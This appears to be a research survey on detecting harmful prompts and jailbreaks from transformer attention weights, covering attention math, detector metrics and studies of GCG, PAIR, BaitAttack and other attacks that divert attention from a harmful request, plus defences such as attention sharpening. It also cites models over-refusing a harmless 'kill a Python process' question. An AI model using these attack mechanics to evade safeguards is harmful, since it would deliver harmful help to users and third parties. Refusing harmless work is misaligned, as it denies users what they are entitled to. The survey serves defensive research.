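# Attention patterns as a signal for detecting harmful prompts and jailbreaks

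## Attention weights and the questions asked of them

A large language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To produce each token, it draws on the text it already has, such as the developer's instructions, the user's message and its own response so far. Attention weights are the proportions, usually unequal, in which it draws on each part of this text. The model already computes these weights, and whoever runs it can record them, so researchers have tried using them to detect harmful prompts and jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They hope the weights on these prompts look different from the weights on other prompts. Some researchers also hope to predict from the weights whether the model will refuse.

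The phrase "attention patterns" leaves a lot unspecified. A single response can involve millions of attention weights, most of which exist only after the model has begun to answer. Researchers also differ in which event they use the weights to predict.

### Scores, weights and entropy

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The 2017 design had eight heads in each layer. Qwen3-14B, an open model discussed below, has 40 layers of 40 heads, so it computes 1,600 sets of attention weights for every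 token.

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current token with the key of every token so far, the current one included. The score of token i is

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

where q is the current token's query, kᵢ is the key of token i, and d is the number of entries in each. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because they suspected that large products would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step, the softmax function, turns the scores into weights:

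aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Tokens that come after the current one get a score of minus infinity, so their weight is zero.

Suppose a user types "Kill process 4127 now", a request to stop a computer program. Suppose also that each word is one token and that a single marker closes the message. At that marker, one head might arrive at these values:

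| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 2 | 7.39 | 0.59 |
| process | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| 4127 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| now | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| closing marker | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Attention entropy puts a number on how widely a head spreads its weights:

H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + … + aₙ ln aₙ)

Here H is 1.15 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The maximum for five tokens is ln 5 = 1.61, when each token gets a weight of 0.2, and the minimum is 0, when one token gets all the weight. An even spread over about three tokens would give roughly the same entropy as this example. The maximum rises with the number of tokens, so prompt length alone can change the entropy.

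The softmax also makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores. If the score of "Kill" rises from 2 to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the weight on "process" falls from 0.22 to 0.11. A low weight on a suspicious word may therefore mean only that some other token scored higher.

### Before and after the first word of the response

A chat model reads the system prompt (the developer's instructions), then the user's message, then the chat-template tokens, which are fixed markers between the message and the response. A transformer's output at each position predicts the next token, so the model predicts the first response token at the last chat-template token. The attention weights behind that prediction are complete before the model has written anything. The table above shows one row of these weights, since its current token is the closing marker. Qwen3-14B would have 1,600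 such rows, all of which a detector could use to stop a prompt before the model answers.

Later rows also depend on the response. If the model begins its response with "To", that word becomes the sixth token, and the model predicts the second response token using a row of six weights computed at "To". The next row requires two response tokens. The weights in each row sum to 1 and are split between the prompt and a growing response, so the prompt's share can shrink simply because the response gets longer.

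"The attention of the first response token" can mean either the attention row at the last template token, which is used to predict the first response token, or the row computed after that token has been added to the text. Only a detector that uses the row at the last template token can act before there is any response text.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines another position before the response, the last token of the user's instruction. At both positions the model can draw on the whole message, but at this one it has not yet processed the template tokens that follow the instruction. This difference matters for the labels discussed below.

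### From millions of weights to a few features

*Feint and Attack* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies each attention weight by four indices: the generation step, the layer, the head and the prompt token. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running such models, returns the weights in a similar arrangement. According to the *Transformers documentation*, the output has one entry per generated token, and each entry holds one array per layer, with a dimension for heads and another for the tokens in the sequence. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 50, Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and 40 heads per layer, produces 50 × 40 × 40 × 100 weights on the prompt, or eight million. A longer prompt produces more, but an ordinary classifier needs the same number of inputs every time, so every study condenses the array somehow.

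The simplest way to summarize the weights is to average them. Pu and colleagues treat a prompt's verbs and nouns as its sensitive words and average the attention weights on them over steps, layers and heads. For the single head in the table, this gives 0.41, the mean of 0.59 and 0.22, even though the request is harmless. The feature measures attention to verbs and nouns, not whether those words are dangerous.

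An average can also hide a specialised head. If one head of 40 puts 0.80 on a word and the other 39 put 0.01 on it, the mean is 0.03, the same as if all 40 heads had put 0.03 there. The maximum distinguishes these cases (0.80 against 0.03), but it cannot distinguish one head at 0.80 from 40 heads at 0.80. The maxima for different tokens can also come from different heads, in which case they no longer add up to 1.

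The order of operations also matters for entropy. If two heads each put all their attention weight on a different token, each has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. Averaging the weights first gives each token a weight of 0.5, and the entropy of that distribution is ln 2, or about 0.69. Pu and colleagues describe computing the entropy of each head before averaging, so the result still reflects how concentrated each head was.

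Some researchers instead keep only the heads that best separate two classes of prompt, which discards any information in the other heads. With 1,600 heads to choose from, a few will separate a small sample by luck, so researchers have to choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.

Grouping tokens is the most interpretable reduction, and the one that brings in most from outside the model. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, studied why harmful requests in verse get past Qwen3-14B. They stopped at 50 generated tokens per prompt to keep memory in bounds, and still produced about 600 gigabytes of weights for their dataset, whose main part held 2,397 prompts. They then reduced each array to 72 numbers (3 phases × 4 layer clusters × 6 token groups):

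| Axis | Before | After | Method | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 40 | 1 | Largest weight from any head | Which head it was, and how many agreed |
| Steps | 50 | 3 | Average over early, middle and late phases | The exact step at which attention shifts |
| Layers | 40 | 4 | Average over clusters: layer 0, layers 1–4, 5–6 and 7–39 | Differences among the 33 layers of the last cluster |
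| Prompt tokens | Varies | 6 | Average over groups such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation | Word order and individual words |

Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that this smooths away local peaks, and that work on individual heads might find specialised ones. The features also already contain an outside judgement about harm, because three other language models marked which words were harmful, figurative or technical. A deployed detector would need that marking for each new prompt. Even the early phase spans 17 generation steps, so none of the 72 numbers is available before the response has started.

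### Weights, head outputs and hidden states

Attention weights determine which tokens a head moves information from. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this as "completely separable" from what information the head moves. They break a head's work into three steps. The head computes a value vector for each token, adds these vectors together in proportion to the attention weights, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix to produce the head output.

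In the running example, the head output is 0.59 times the value of "Kill", plus 0.22 times the value of "process", and so on, all passed through the output matrix. If the value vector of "Kill" were close to zero, the 0.59 would have almost no effect downstream. Two prompts could also produce identical weights and very different outputs, because the same 0.22 might fall on "process" in one and on "neighbour" in the other. The weights alone give a detector information about a word's meaning only to the extent that the meaning changed the scores. This limitation is one source of a long dispute over whether attention weights explain what a model does.

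The hidden state, also called the residual stream, is further along still. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the heads of a layer as reading from the residual streams of earlier positions and writing the sum of their outputs into the current one. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the hidden state of token t at layer l is

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

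where Attn is the summed head outputs and MLP the contribution of the feed-forward network. A hidden state thus accumulates everything that every layer so far has added to the token. It is a richer signal than a row of weights, and a harder one to read, since its entries do not correspond to words in the prompt.

### Four labels for one exchange

Papers on this subject try to detect at least four different things: harmful requests, jailbreak prompts, refusals by the model, and harmful answers. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which presents a moderation tool with separate verdicts on prompts, responses and refusals, illustrates part of the difference with the question "How to kill a Python process?" The question is innocent because Python is a programming language, but some models refuse it as if it were about violence. A user who gets this refusal might rewrite the question in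 the style of a jailbreak prompt and get a correct answer.

| Exchange | Request harmful? | Jailbreak prompt? | Model refuses? | Answer harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, correct answer | No | No | No | No |
| Plain question, refusal | No | No | Yes | No |
| Question rewritten as a jailbreak, correct answer | No | Yes | No | No |

A harmful request can also get a harmless answer, even when the model doesn't refuse. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for tools that judge responses, pairs each harmful prompt with three kinds of safe response: a refusal, a prevention and a redirection. A study that counts every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak would count the redirection as one.

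The gap between harmful prompts and harmful responses is large in practice. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and collected 41,944 prompt–response pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but a language model judged only 3.66% of the responses harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

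The 50.46% figure needs careful interpretation because the "malicious" label covers two kinds of prompt. For 520 prompts, it means a harmful instruction. For the other 2,658, it means a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in data that tries to replace the user's or developer's instruction and may not ask for anything harmful. The figure therefore doesn't show how often models respond safely to harmful requests alone, but it does show that a ready-made prompt label is a poor proxy for the outcome.

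Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation inside the model. In three open chat models, they computed the average hidden state of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then measured which average was more similar to harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the instruction, these requests mostly resembled the average for requests of the same harmfulness. They mostly resembled the average for requests that got the same response, whether refusal or answer, at the last template token, though in Llama 2 this emerged only in the later layers. A signal from one position may therefore work for one label but not for another.

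The choice of comparison prompts raises the same problem. If every jailbreak prompt in a dataset is harmful and every benign prompt is short and direct, a classifier can score well by recognising elaborate wording. Rao and colleagues guarded against this by training on thousands of benign prompts rewritten with jailbreak tactics as well as the harmful ones.

### How studies score a detector

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of positive cases that the detector catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases, usually benign prompts, that the detector flags.

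AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign prompts score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Precision falls as positive cases become rarer, while AUROC stays the same. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, tested on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, for a precision of 0.95. On 10,000 cases of which 3.56% are positive, the rate in the test set of Mishra and colleagues, the same detector raises about 320 correct alarms and 482 false ones. Its precision drops to 0.40 and its F1 drops from 0.92 to 0.55. Many studies test on balanced sets, so their precision and F1 do not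 carry over to ordinary traffic.

Detectors also score worse on labels they weren't built to predict. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.05 when Mishra and colleagues showed it only the prompts and scored it on whether the responses were harmful. Rao and colleagues found a similar problem with its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, on responses to prompts that test for needless refusals. It identified harmful responses with an F1 of 90.8 (out of 100), but its F1 for refusals was 64.1 when they counted each "safe" verdict as a refusal and each "harmful" one as compliance. Matching stock refusal phrases, which is how Zhao and colleagues and many others decide whether a model refused, scored only somewhat better, at 71.0.

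Three annotators judged each item in the *WildGuard* test set. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for the harmfulness of the prompt and 0.50 for the harmfulness of the response. Some of a detector's apparent errors on the two harm labels will therefore reflect disagreement among people about what is harmful.

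## Comparing attention in refused and successful attempts

The simplest way to look for a signal is to compare attempts that a model refused with those that worked. Pu and colleagues compared average attention weights across five jailbreak methods, and Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tracked the weights over the course of an attack. Both found less attention on the harmful part of the prompt where attacks succeeded more often. It is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from the attack's wording and how much from the prompt being longer.

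### Attention on sensitive words

Pu and colleagues started from single examples on Llama 2 7B. In an attempt that the model refused, attention stayed on the harmful verb and noun. In one that succeeded, it had moved to the harmless task written around them. To measure this over many prompts, they used the average described earlier, the attention on sensitive words (ASW):

ASW = (1/Z) × Σ a(t, l, h, i), summed over all t, l and h, and over every i in S

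Here a(t, l, h, i) is the weight on prompt token i at step t, layer l and head h, S is the set of verbs and nouns, and Z turns the sum into an average.

They ran five published jailbreak methods on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether each attempt succeeded.

| Method | ASW, Llama 2 7B | ASW, Llama 2 13B | ASW, average | Success, 7B | Success, 13B | Success, average |
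|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.0096 | 0.0092 | 0.0094 | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 0.0091 | 0.0090 | 23% | 29% | 26% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 0.0085 | 0.0086 | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 0.0072 | 0.0071 | 43% | 67% | 55% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 0.0048 | 0.0053 | 65% | 86% | 76% |

From PAIR to BaitAttack, average attention falls from 0.0094 to 0.0053 while success rises from 14% to 76%. (The published 0.0053 repeats the 7B figure. The mean of the two models is about 0.0051.)

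The trend is clear, but individual results follow it less closely than the averages do. ReNeLLM gets almost the same attention score on both models, 0.0070 and 0.0072, but succeeds 43% of the time on one and 67% on the other. Success rates also depend on how responses are judged. Pu and colleagues also counted successes by matching responses against fixed rules, and by that count DeepInception's average success rate was 66% instead of 27%. This was twice TAP's rate by the same count, at nearly the same level of attention.

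A bigger problem is that the table contains averages for five methods, but a detector has to classify individual prompts. If every PAIR prompt scored exactly 0.0094 and every BaitAttack prompt exactly 0.0053, whether or not the attempt worked, the averages would be the same. The score would distinguish the two methods perfectly but would not show which prompts had succeeded within either method, so its AUROC within each would be 0.5. In a pool of 100 prompts from each method, the AUROC for success would still be 0.81, because most of the successes would be BaitAttack prompts and most of the failures PAIR prompts.

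To rule this out, Pu and colleagues would have to compare successful and failed prompts from the same method. The table also has no benign prompts, so it gives no estimate of how many harmless users a threshold on this score would block. The detector they went on to build uses attention entropy instead, and a later section covers it.

### What prompt length does on its own

Because the attention weights in a row add up to 1, a longer prompt leaves less for each word on average. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 12-token prompt, four sensitive words receive 4/12 of the attention, or 33%. In a 240-token prompt, the same four words receive 4/240, or 1.7%. Their share falls twentyfold because the prompt is longer, even though nothing has diverted the head's attention from them.

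Real heads are not uniform, but a head that favours the sensitive words runs into the same problem. Suppose it gives each of them a score of 2 and every other token a score of 0:

| | 12 tokens | 240 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the four words, uniform head | 33% | 1.7% |
| Share on the four words, head that favours them | 79% | 11% |
| Weight per sensitive word ÷ weight per other word, same head | 7.4 | 7.4 |

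The head's preference hasn't changed, as the last row shows. Only the amount of competition has.

This effect is large enough to account for all the differences in the table of five methods. Under uniform attention, the average weight per word is 1 divided by the number of tokens, so PAIR's score of 0.0094 corresponds to about 106 tokens and BaitAttack's score of 0.0053 to about 189. Length alone would produce the whole difference between them if BaitAttack prompts were 1.8 times as long as PAIR prompts. Pu and colleagues describe no control for length, so it is unclear whether they were.

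Response length matters too, because refusals tend to be short and the formula averages over generation steps. With a 100-token prompt and uniform attention over all preceding tokens, the average weight per prompt token is 0.0092 over a 20-token refusal and 0.0046 over a 300-token answer. Attention to the prompt would then look lower in successful attempts simply because their responses are longer. Renormalising the weights over the prompt alone or measuring only at the last template token would prevent this.

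The cleanest way to control for prompt length is to compare successful and failed prompts that have the same number of tokens and contain the same harmful request. Where that isn't possible, a researcher can pad the plain request with harmless text to the length of the jailbreak prompt, or use the ratio in the last row of the table above. The ratio cancels only length, so it would still change if the head attended unusually strongly to the added text, which is the kind of diversion the researcher wants to detect.

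*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) ran the padding experiment on guardrail models, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. It placed unsafe passages in filtered Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. In six guardrail models, the share of attention on the unsafe passage at the moment of decision fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The filler was harmless, and nobody was attacking the models. Uniform attention would have fallen 128-fold, in line with the growth in length, so attention clearly favoured the unsafe text.

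For comparison, the researchers repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the same length. Attention on it then rose slightly instead of falling, which suggests that the earlier fall was caused by the lower proportion of unsafe text rather than by length itself.

Across 15 guardrails, the share of unsafe texts caught fell in a similar way, from 76% to 25% with harmless filler and from 85% to 68% with repeated passages. Over 48 combinations of model and length, attention and detection still correlated at 0.56 after Chen and colleagues controlled for length. These are averages over many texts, so they share the weakness of the five method averages, but they suggest that dilution is more than a measurement artefact, and that a model may really fail to detect a harmful request because so much other text surrounds it.

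Even if so, low attention is a poor detection signal, because a long contract or a pasted chapter of a novel also leaves little attention for each verb and noun. A filter with a threshold on the average attention to those words would flag both.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) observed dilution in the chat model Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it 100 harmful requests, first in plain wording and then in jailbreak wording, and measured its attention on 13 tokens at the start of the input that were the same in every prompt. The average share of attention on these tokens fell from 0.383 to 0.225 with the jailbreak wording, and 27 of the reworded requests succeeded. If those 27 had lost all their attention on the 13 tokens and the rest had lost none, the average would have fallen only to about 0.28, assuming that the 27 started near the average. Attention on these tokens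 must therefore have fallen in failed attempts as well.

Luo and colleagues also checked their results by dividing by the attention on the 13 tokens, which is another way to correct for length because those tokens never change. Length doesn't dominate every attention feature, since it explained only about 4% of the variance in the score that their classifier computed from individual heads.

### Attention Slipping

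Hu and colleagues divide a jailbreak prompt into an "unsafe prototype" (the part expressing the harmful request) and the context the attacker adds before or after it. They took 100 requests from AdvBench and generated the attacks themselves, so they knew which tokens belonged to the request, which a deployed detector would not know.

They measure attention at the last template token. For each head they add up the weights on the request and divide by the sum for the same request with no attack context:

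attention rate = (attention on the request with the added context) / (attention on the request alone)

If a head puts 0.40 of its attention on the bare request and 0.12 on the same request inside an attack, the rate is 0.3. Because the rate is a ratio, a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 in a weak head counts as much as a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 in a strong one.

The main experiment uses GCG, an automated attack that adds a suffix to the request. Hu and colleagues fixed the suffix at 60 tokens and ran the attack for 2,000 steps on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Attention rates fell in all four models during the attack. In Gemma 2, the median over heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

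This comparison controls for length, though apparently not by design. The suffix has 60 tokens at both the start and end of the attack, so the fall from 0.8 to 0.3 must come from the change in its tokens. Only the baseline is shorter, because it has no suffix. That difference in length can explain at most the drop from 1 to 0.8.

For two other attacks, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, the researchers had no clear path from a failing prompt to a working one, so they worked backwards. They replaced 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 0% of the attacker's context with the placeholder "x", and did the same for GCG. As more of the original context remained, the success rate rose and the attention rate fell. Replacing tokens one for one keeps the length roughly constant, so simple dilution by a longer prompt doesn't explain the fall in attention either.

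The shift in attention may still have little to do with jailbreaks. A row of x's gives a head almost nothing to attend to, and ordinary prose in the same place might also draw attention away from the request. Hu and colleagues would need to test harmless text of equal length to see whether the jailbreak itself causes the shift. The GCG result has a similar gap, since any odd string of tokens might attract attention whether or not it makes the model comply.

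Their own results give some reason to doubt that the decline in attention is enough to cause a jailbreak. Attention also fell in Llama 3.1 without a defence, yet GCG succeeded in only 11% of attempts against it. Splitting the Llama 3.1 prompts by outcome would have tested the link directly, but the published distributions pool all the prompts and show the spread over heads and layers.

### Defences that restore attention

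Hu and colleagues next measured attention under two existing defences against GCG. Token Highlighter uses gradients to find the tokens most critical to a jailbreak and shrinks their embeddings, the vectors that initially represent them in the model. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, and combines the model's responses. As the researchers strengthened either defence, fewer attacks succeeded and the attention rate on the request rose again.

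This fits their account, but both defences also damage the attacker's text. A damaged suffix might stop working for a reason unrelated to attention and draw less attention as a side effect. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the attention while leaving the prompt alone, as the experiments in the next section do.

Hu and colleagues' own defence, Attention Sharpening, comes closer to that. It divides the attention scores for the prompt by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax, and keeps the total attention on the prompt unchanged. This shifts attention from tokens with low weights to tokens with high weights. In the earlier example, "Kill process 4127 now", a temperature of 0.5 would raise the weight on "Kill" from 0.59 to 0.85 and lower the weight on "process" from 0.22 to 0.12.

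They tested it on prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking that had all succeeded against the undefended models, which is why the success rate without a defence is 100%. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged the responses. For quality on ordinary tasks, they used the share of 805 benign instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. The figures are averages over the four models:

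| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Win rate on benign instructions | Additional computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% | None |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% | 20 times the forward passes |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% | None |

On average, Attention Sharpening stops about half of the attacks and lowers the win rate by 2.4 points. Token Highlighter does slightly better on both measures, so the main argument for sharpening is its lower overhead. Results vary widely between models. With sharpening, 28% of attacks still work on Gemma 2 and 75% on Mistral. On Llama 3.1, 47% still work, compared with 28% for Token Highlighter at nearly the same win rate.

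Sharpening still reduced attack success when the researchers ran GCG directly against the sharpened models. The average success rate fell from 42% without sharpening to 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Nearly all of the reduction came from models that were easy to attack without sharpening. Qwen2.5 went from 63% to 11%, while Llama 3.1 only went from 11% to 9%. Lower temperatures also make ordinary answers worse.

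None of this shows that sharpening works by restoring attention to the harmful request. Sharpening strengthens whichever tokens already have the most attention, and during a successful attack those may well be in the attacker's text. Hu and colleagues accept this and propose two routes to safety. The model may focus on the request and refuse, or it may focus on the attacker's context and lose track of the task. The second route would reduce attention to the request even further. Success rates and win rates can't distinguish between the two routes.

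Chen and colleagues tried a narrower version on guardrail models in 2026, sharpening only the heads that consistently favour the unsafe passage over the filler. With settings chosen by text length, this method improved average performance over five benchmarks by 13%. Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one, a simpler remedy for dilution, improved average performance by 22%. Chunking raises the proportion of unsafe text in each input without changing the attention mechanism.

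### Reasoning models

When a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, that reasoning also dilutes attention to the prompt. If a 200-token prompt precedes 4,000 tokens of reasoning, uniform attention would give the whole prompt less than 5%. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that attention to the original input decays as the reasoning grows, and they attribute a loss of safety to this decay.

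They compared refusal rates on AdvBench with reasoning switched off and with up to 4,096 tokens of it. Two of their models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6, can run in both modes, so the comparison doesn't mix in differences between models:

| Prompts | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | GLM-4.6, no reasoning | GLM-4.6, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
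| FlipAttack | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| PAP | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

Reasoning made both models refuse less often under all three attacks, by 6 to 35 percentage points. The dilution account makes the results for plain requests hard to explain, because these requests must also share attention with the reasoning, yet the models still refused almost all of them. The reasoning may have been shorter for plain requests, since 4,096 tokens was a limit and not a fixed length, but dilution alone evidently doesn't produce a harmful answer. Reasoning also changes much else about how a model arrives at its response, so the gap in refusals can't be attributed to attention without a more direct test.

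Wu and colleagues propose a defence that keeps re-emphasising the input while the model reasons and needs no retraining. The idea might be useful outside safety, because they found a similar weakness in mathematics problems that contained nothing to refuse. When they placed competition problems inside nested scenarios, Qwen3-14B lost 9% of its original accuracy without reasoning and 33% with the longer reasoning limit.

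## Experiments that block or transplant attention

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's behaviour well before anyone used attention to study jailbreaks. The debate began with small text classifiers, but it also matters for interpreting the differences described so far.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mostly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text word by word.

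Neither expectation held consistently. On movie reviews, the weights agreed only weakly with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance, with an average rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction the same. They found such alternatives for a large share of the texts in most of their datasets.

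They suspect that the problem arises before the attention layer. A recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector, so a weight on "was" is partly a weight on other words. In simpler models without this mixing, the correlation on movie reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers also mix information between words. In "Kill process 4127 now", the vector for "now" can contain information about "Kill" after the first layer, so a later head could pick up the verb from "now" while giving "Kill" itself almost no attention.

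Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the test was too easy to fail. The average movie review in this dataset has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Jain and Wallace also chose new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending differently. They succeeded, although the attention weights could not move as far from the originals as in the earlier test. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On movie reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights trained to be different. The original weights evidently contained information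 about which words matter, even though other weights could produce the same predictions. On one of the four datasets, however, the altered weights did just as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can offer "an explanation; not the explanation". Later work narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train altered weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed on both tasks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that whether attention counts as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

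A detector can use attention weights that predict a model's response without causing it. Suppose a head's value vectors are all close to zero, so its output has almost no effect. Its attention weights could still differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, because the weights and the response both depend on the prompt. A head can also affect the response even though its weights don't help predict it. If a model could read the request only through one head, blocking that head would change every response, yet its weights might look the same whether the model refused or answered.

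When attackers adapt, it matters whether low attention to a harmful request causes a jailbreak to work or merely accompanies it. If it is the cause, restoring the attention should bring back the refusal. Otherwise, an attacker may find a prompt that restores the attention and still works.

### Blocking the path from a suffix to the response

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) changed attention directly, without changing the prompt. They studied suffixes from GCG, the automated attack described earlier, mainly on the small open model Gemma 2 2B. GCG had optimised each of their 1,200 suffixes against a single harmful request. They combined every suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, making almost 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded the responses from 0 to 1, with at least 0.65 counting as a success and at most 0.35 as a failure.

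Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality. The suffixes GCG produced were all 20 tokens long, so dilution by a longer prompt can't explain why some work on more requests than others.

A suffix can influence the response through the chat-template tokens, which can attend to it before the response begins, and through the response tokens, which can attend to it later. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attempts, blocked one route at a time, and counted how many attempts then failed. They blocked a route by setting its attention scores to minus infinity in every layer, which makes the attention weights zero.

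Almost all of them failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking the other routes stopped a jailbreak only occasionally.

GCG suffixes must do more than supply the opening words of a response. GCG optimises them to make the model begin by agreeing, and the first words strongly affect the rest, so blocking the route might have worked only by removing that beginning. To test this, the researchers kept the route blocked and forced the response to start with neutral tokens or an agreeing word, and nearly all the attempts still failed. When they supplied a full agreeing phrase, blocking still stopped more than 60% of the successful attempts for most suffixes.

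The experiment doesn't fully isolate the suffix's effect, because the softmax redistributes whatever attention the suffix loses. Suppose the last template token gives 0.60 of its attention to the suffix, 0.10 to the harmful request and 0.30 to everything else. With the suffix blocked, the request's share rises to 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. The model might refuse because it no longer receives information from the suffix, or because it now receives more from the request.

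### Transplanting attention outputs

Blocking shows that the jailbreak depends on this route. To test whether the route is enough for the jailbreak to succeed, Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 300 failed attempts with successful attempts at the same request. They reran each failed prompt, replacing the attention output (the sum of the head outputs) at the template tokens in every layer with the attention output from the successful attempt.

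Most of the failed attempts then succeeded. Extending the transplant to the first few response tokens increased success only a little. For these attacks, much of what decides the outcome is in place before the model writes anything, which is encouraging for a detector that has to act at that point.

The transplant, however, copies head outputs, which combine attention weights with value vectors. It shows that the information reaching the template tokens can cause a jailbreak, but not that changing the attention weights alone would do so, or that a detector could recognise the change from those weights.

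### The dominance score

To measure how much a group of tokens contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate a dominance score:

D(T) = (y_T · y) / (y · y)

Here y is the full attention output at the last template token in one layer, and y_T is the part that comes from the tokens in group T, summed over all heads. The scores of all groups add up to 1.

Suppose the suffix contributes the vector (3, 1), the harmful request contributes (1, −1), and other tokens contribute nothing. The total output is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has 4/16, or 0.25. A token with a high attention weight but a value vector close to zero would score near 0. Unlike an attention weight, the score can be negative, which happens when a token's contribution points against the total output.

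The idea of considering more than the raw weight came out of the older dispute. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods, lists several remedies for problems with raw weights, including work from 2020 that took the size of these contributed vectors into account.

Ben-Tov and colleagues added six kinds of suffix to 30 harmful requests and averaged dominance over the upper half of the layers. The suffixes included GCG suffixes, random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreak instructions. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, and the request's own dominance fell sharply. A threshold high enough to single out GCG could therefore miss the handwritten jailbreaks. GCG suffixes also stood out on benign requests, so high dominance doesn't mean that the request is harmful.

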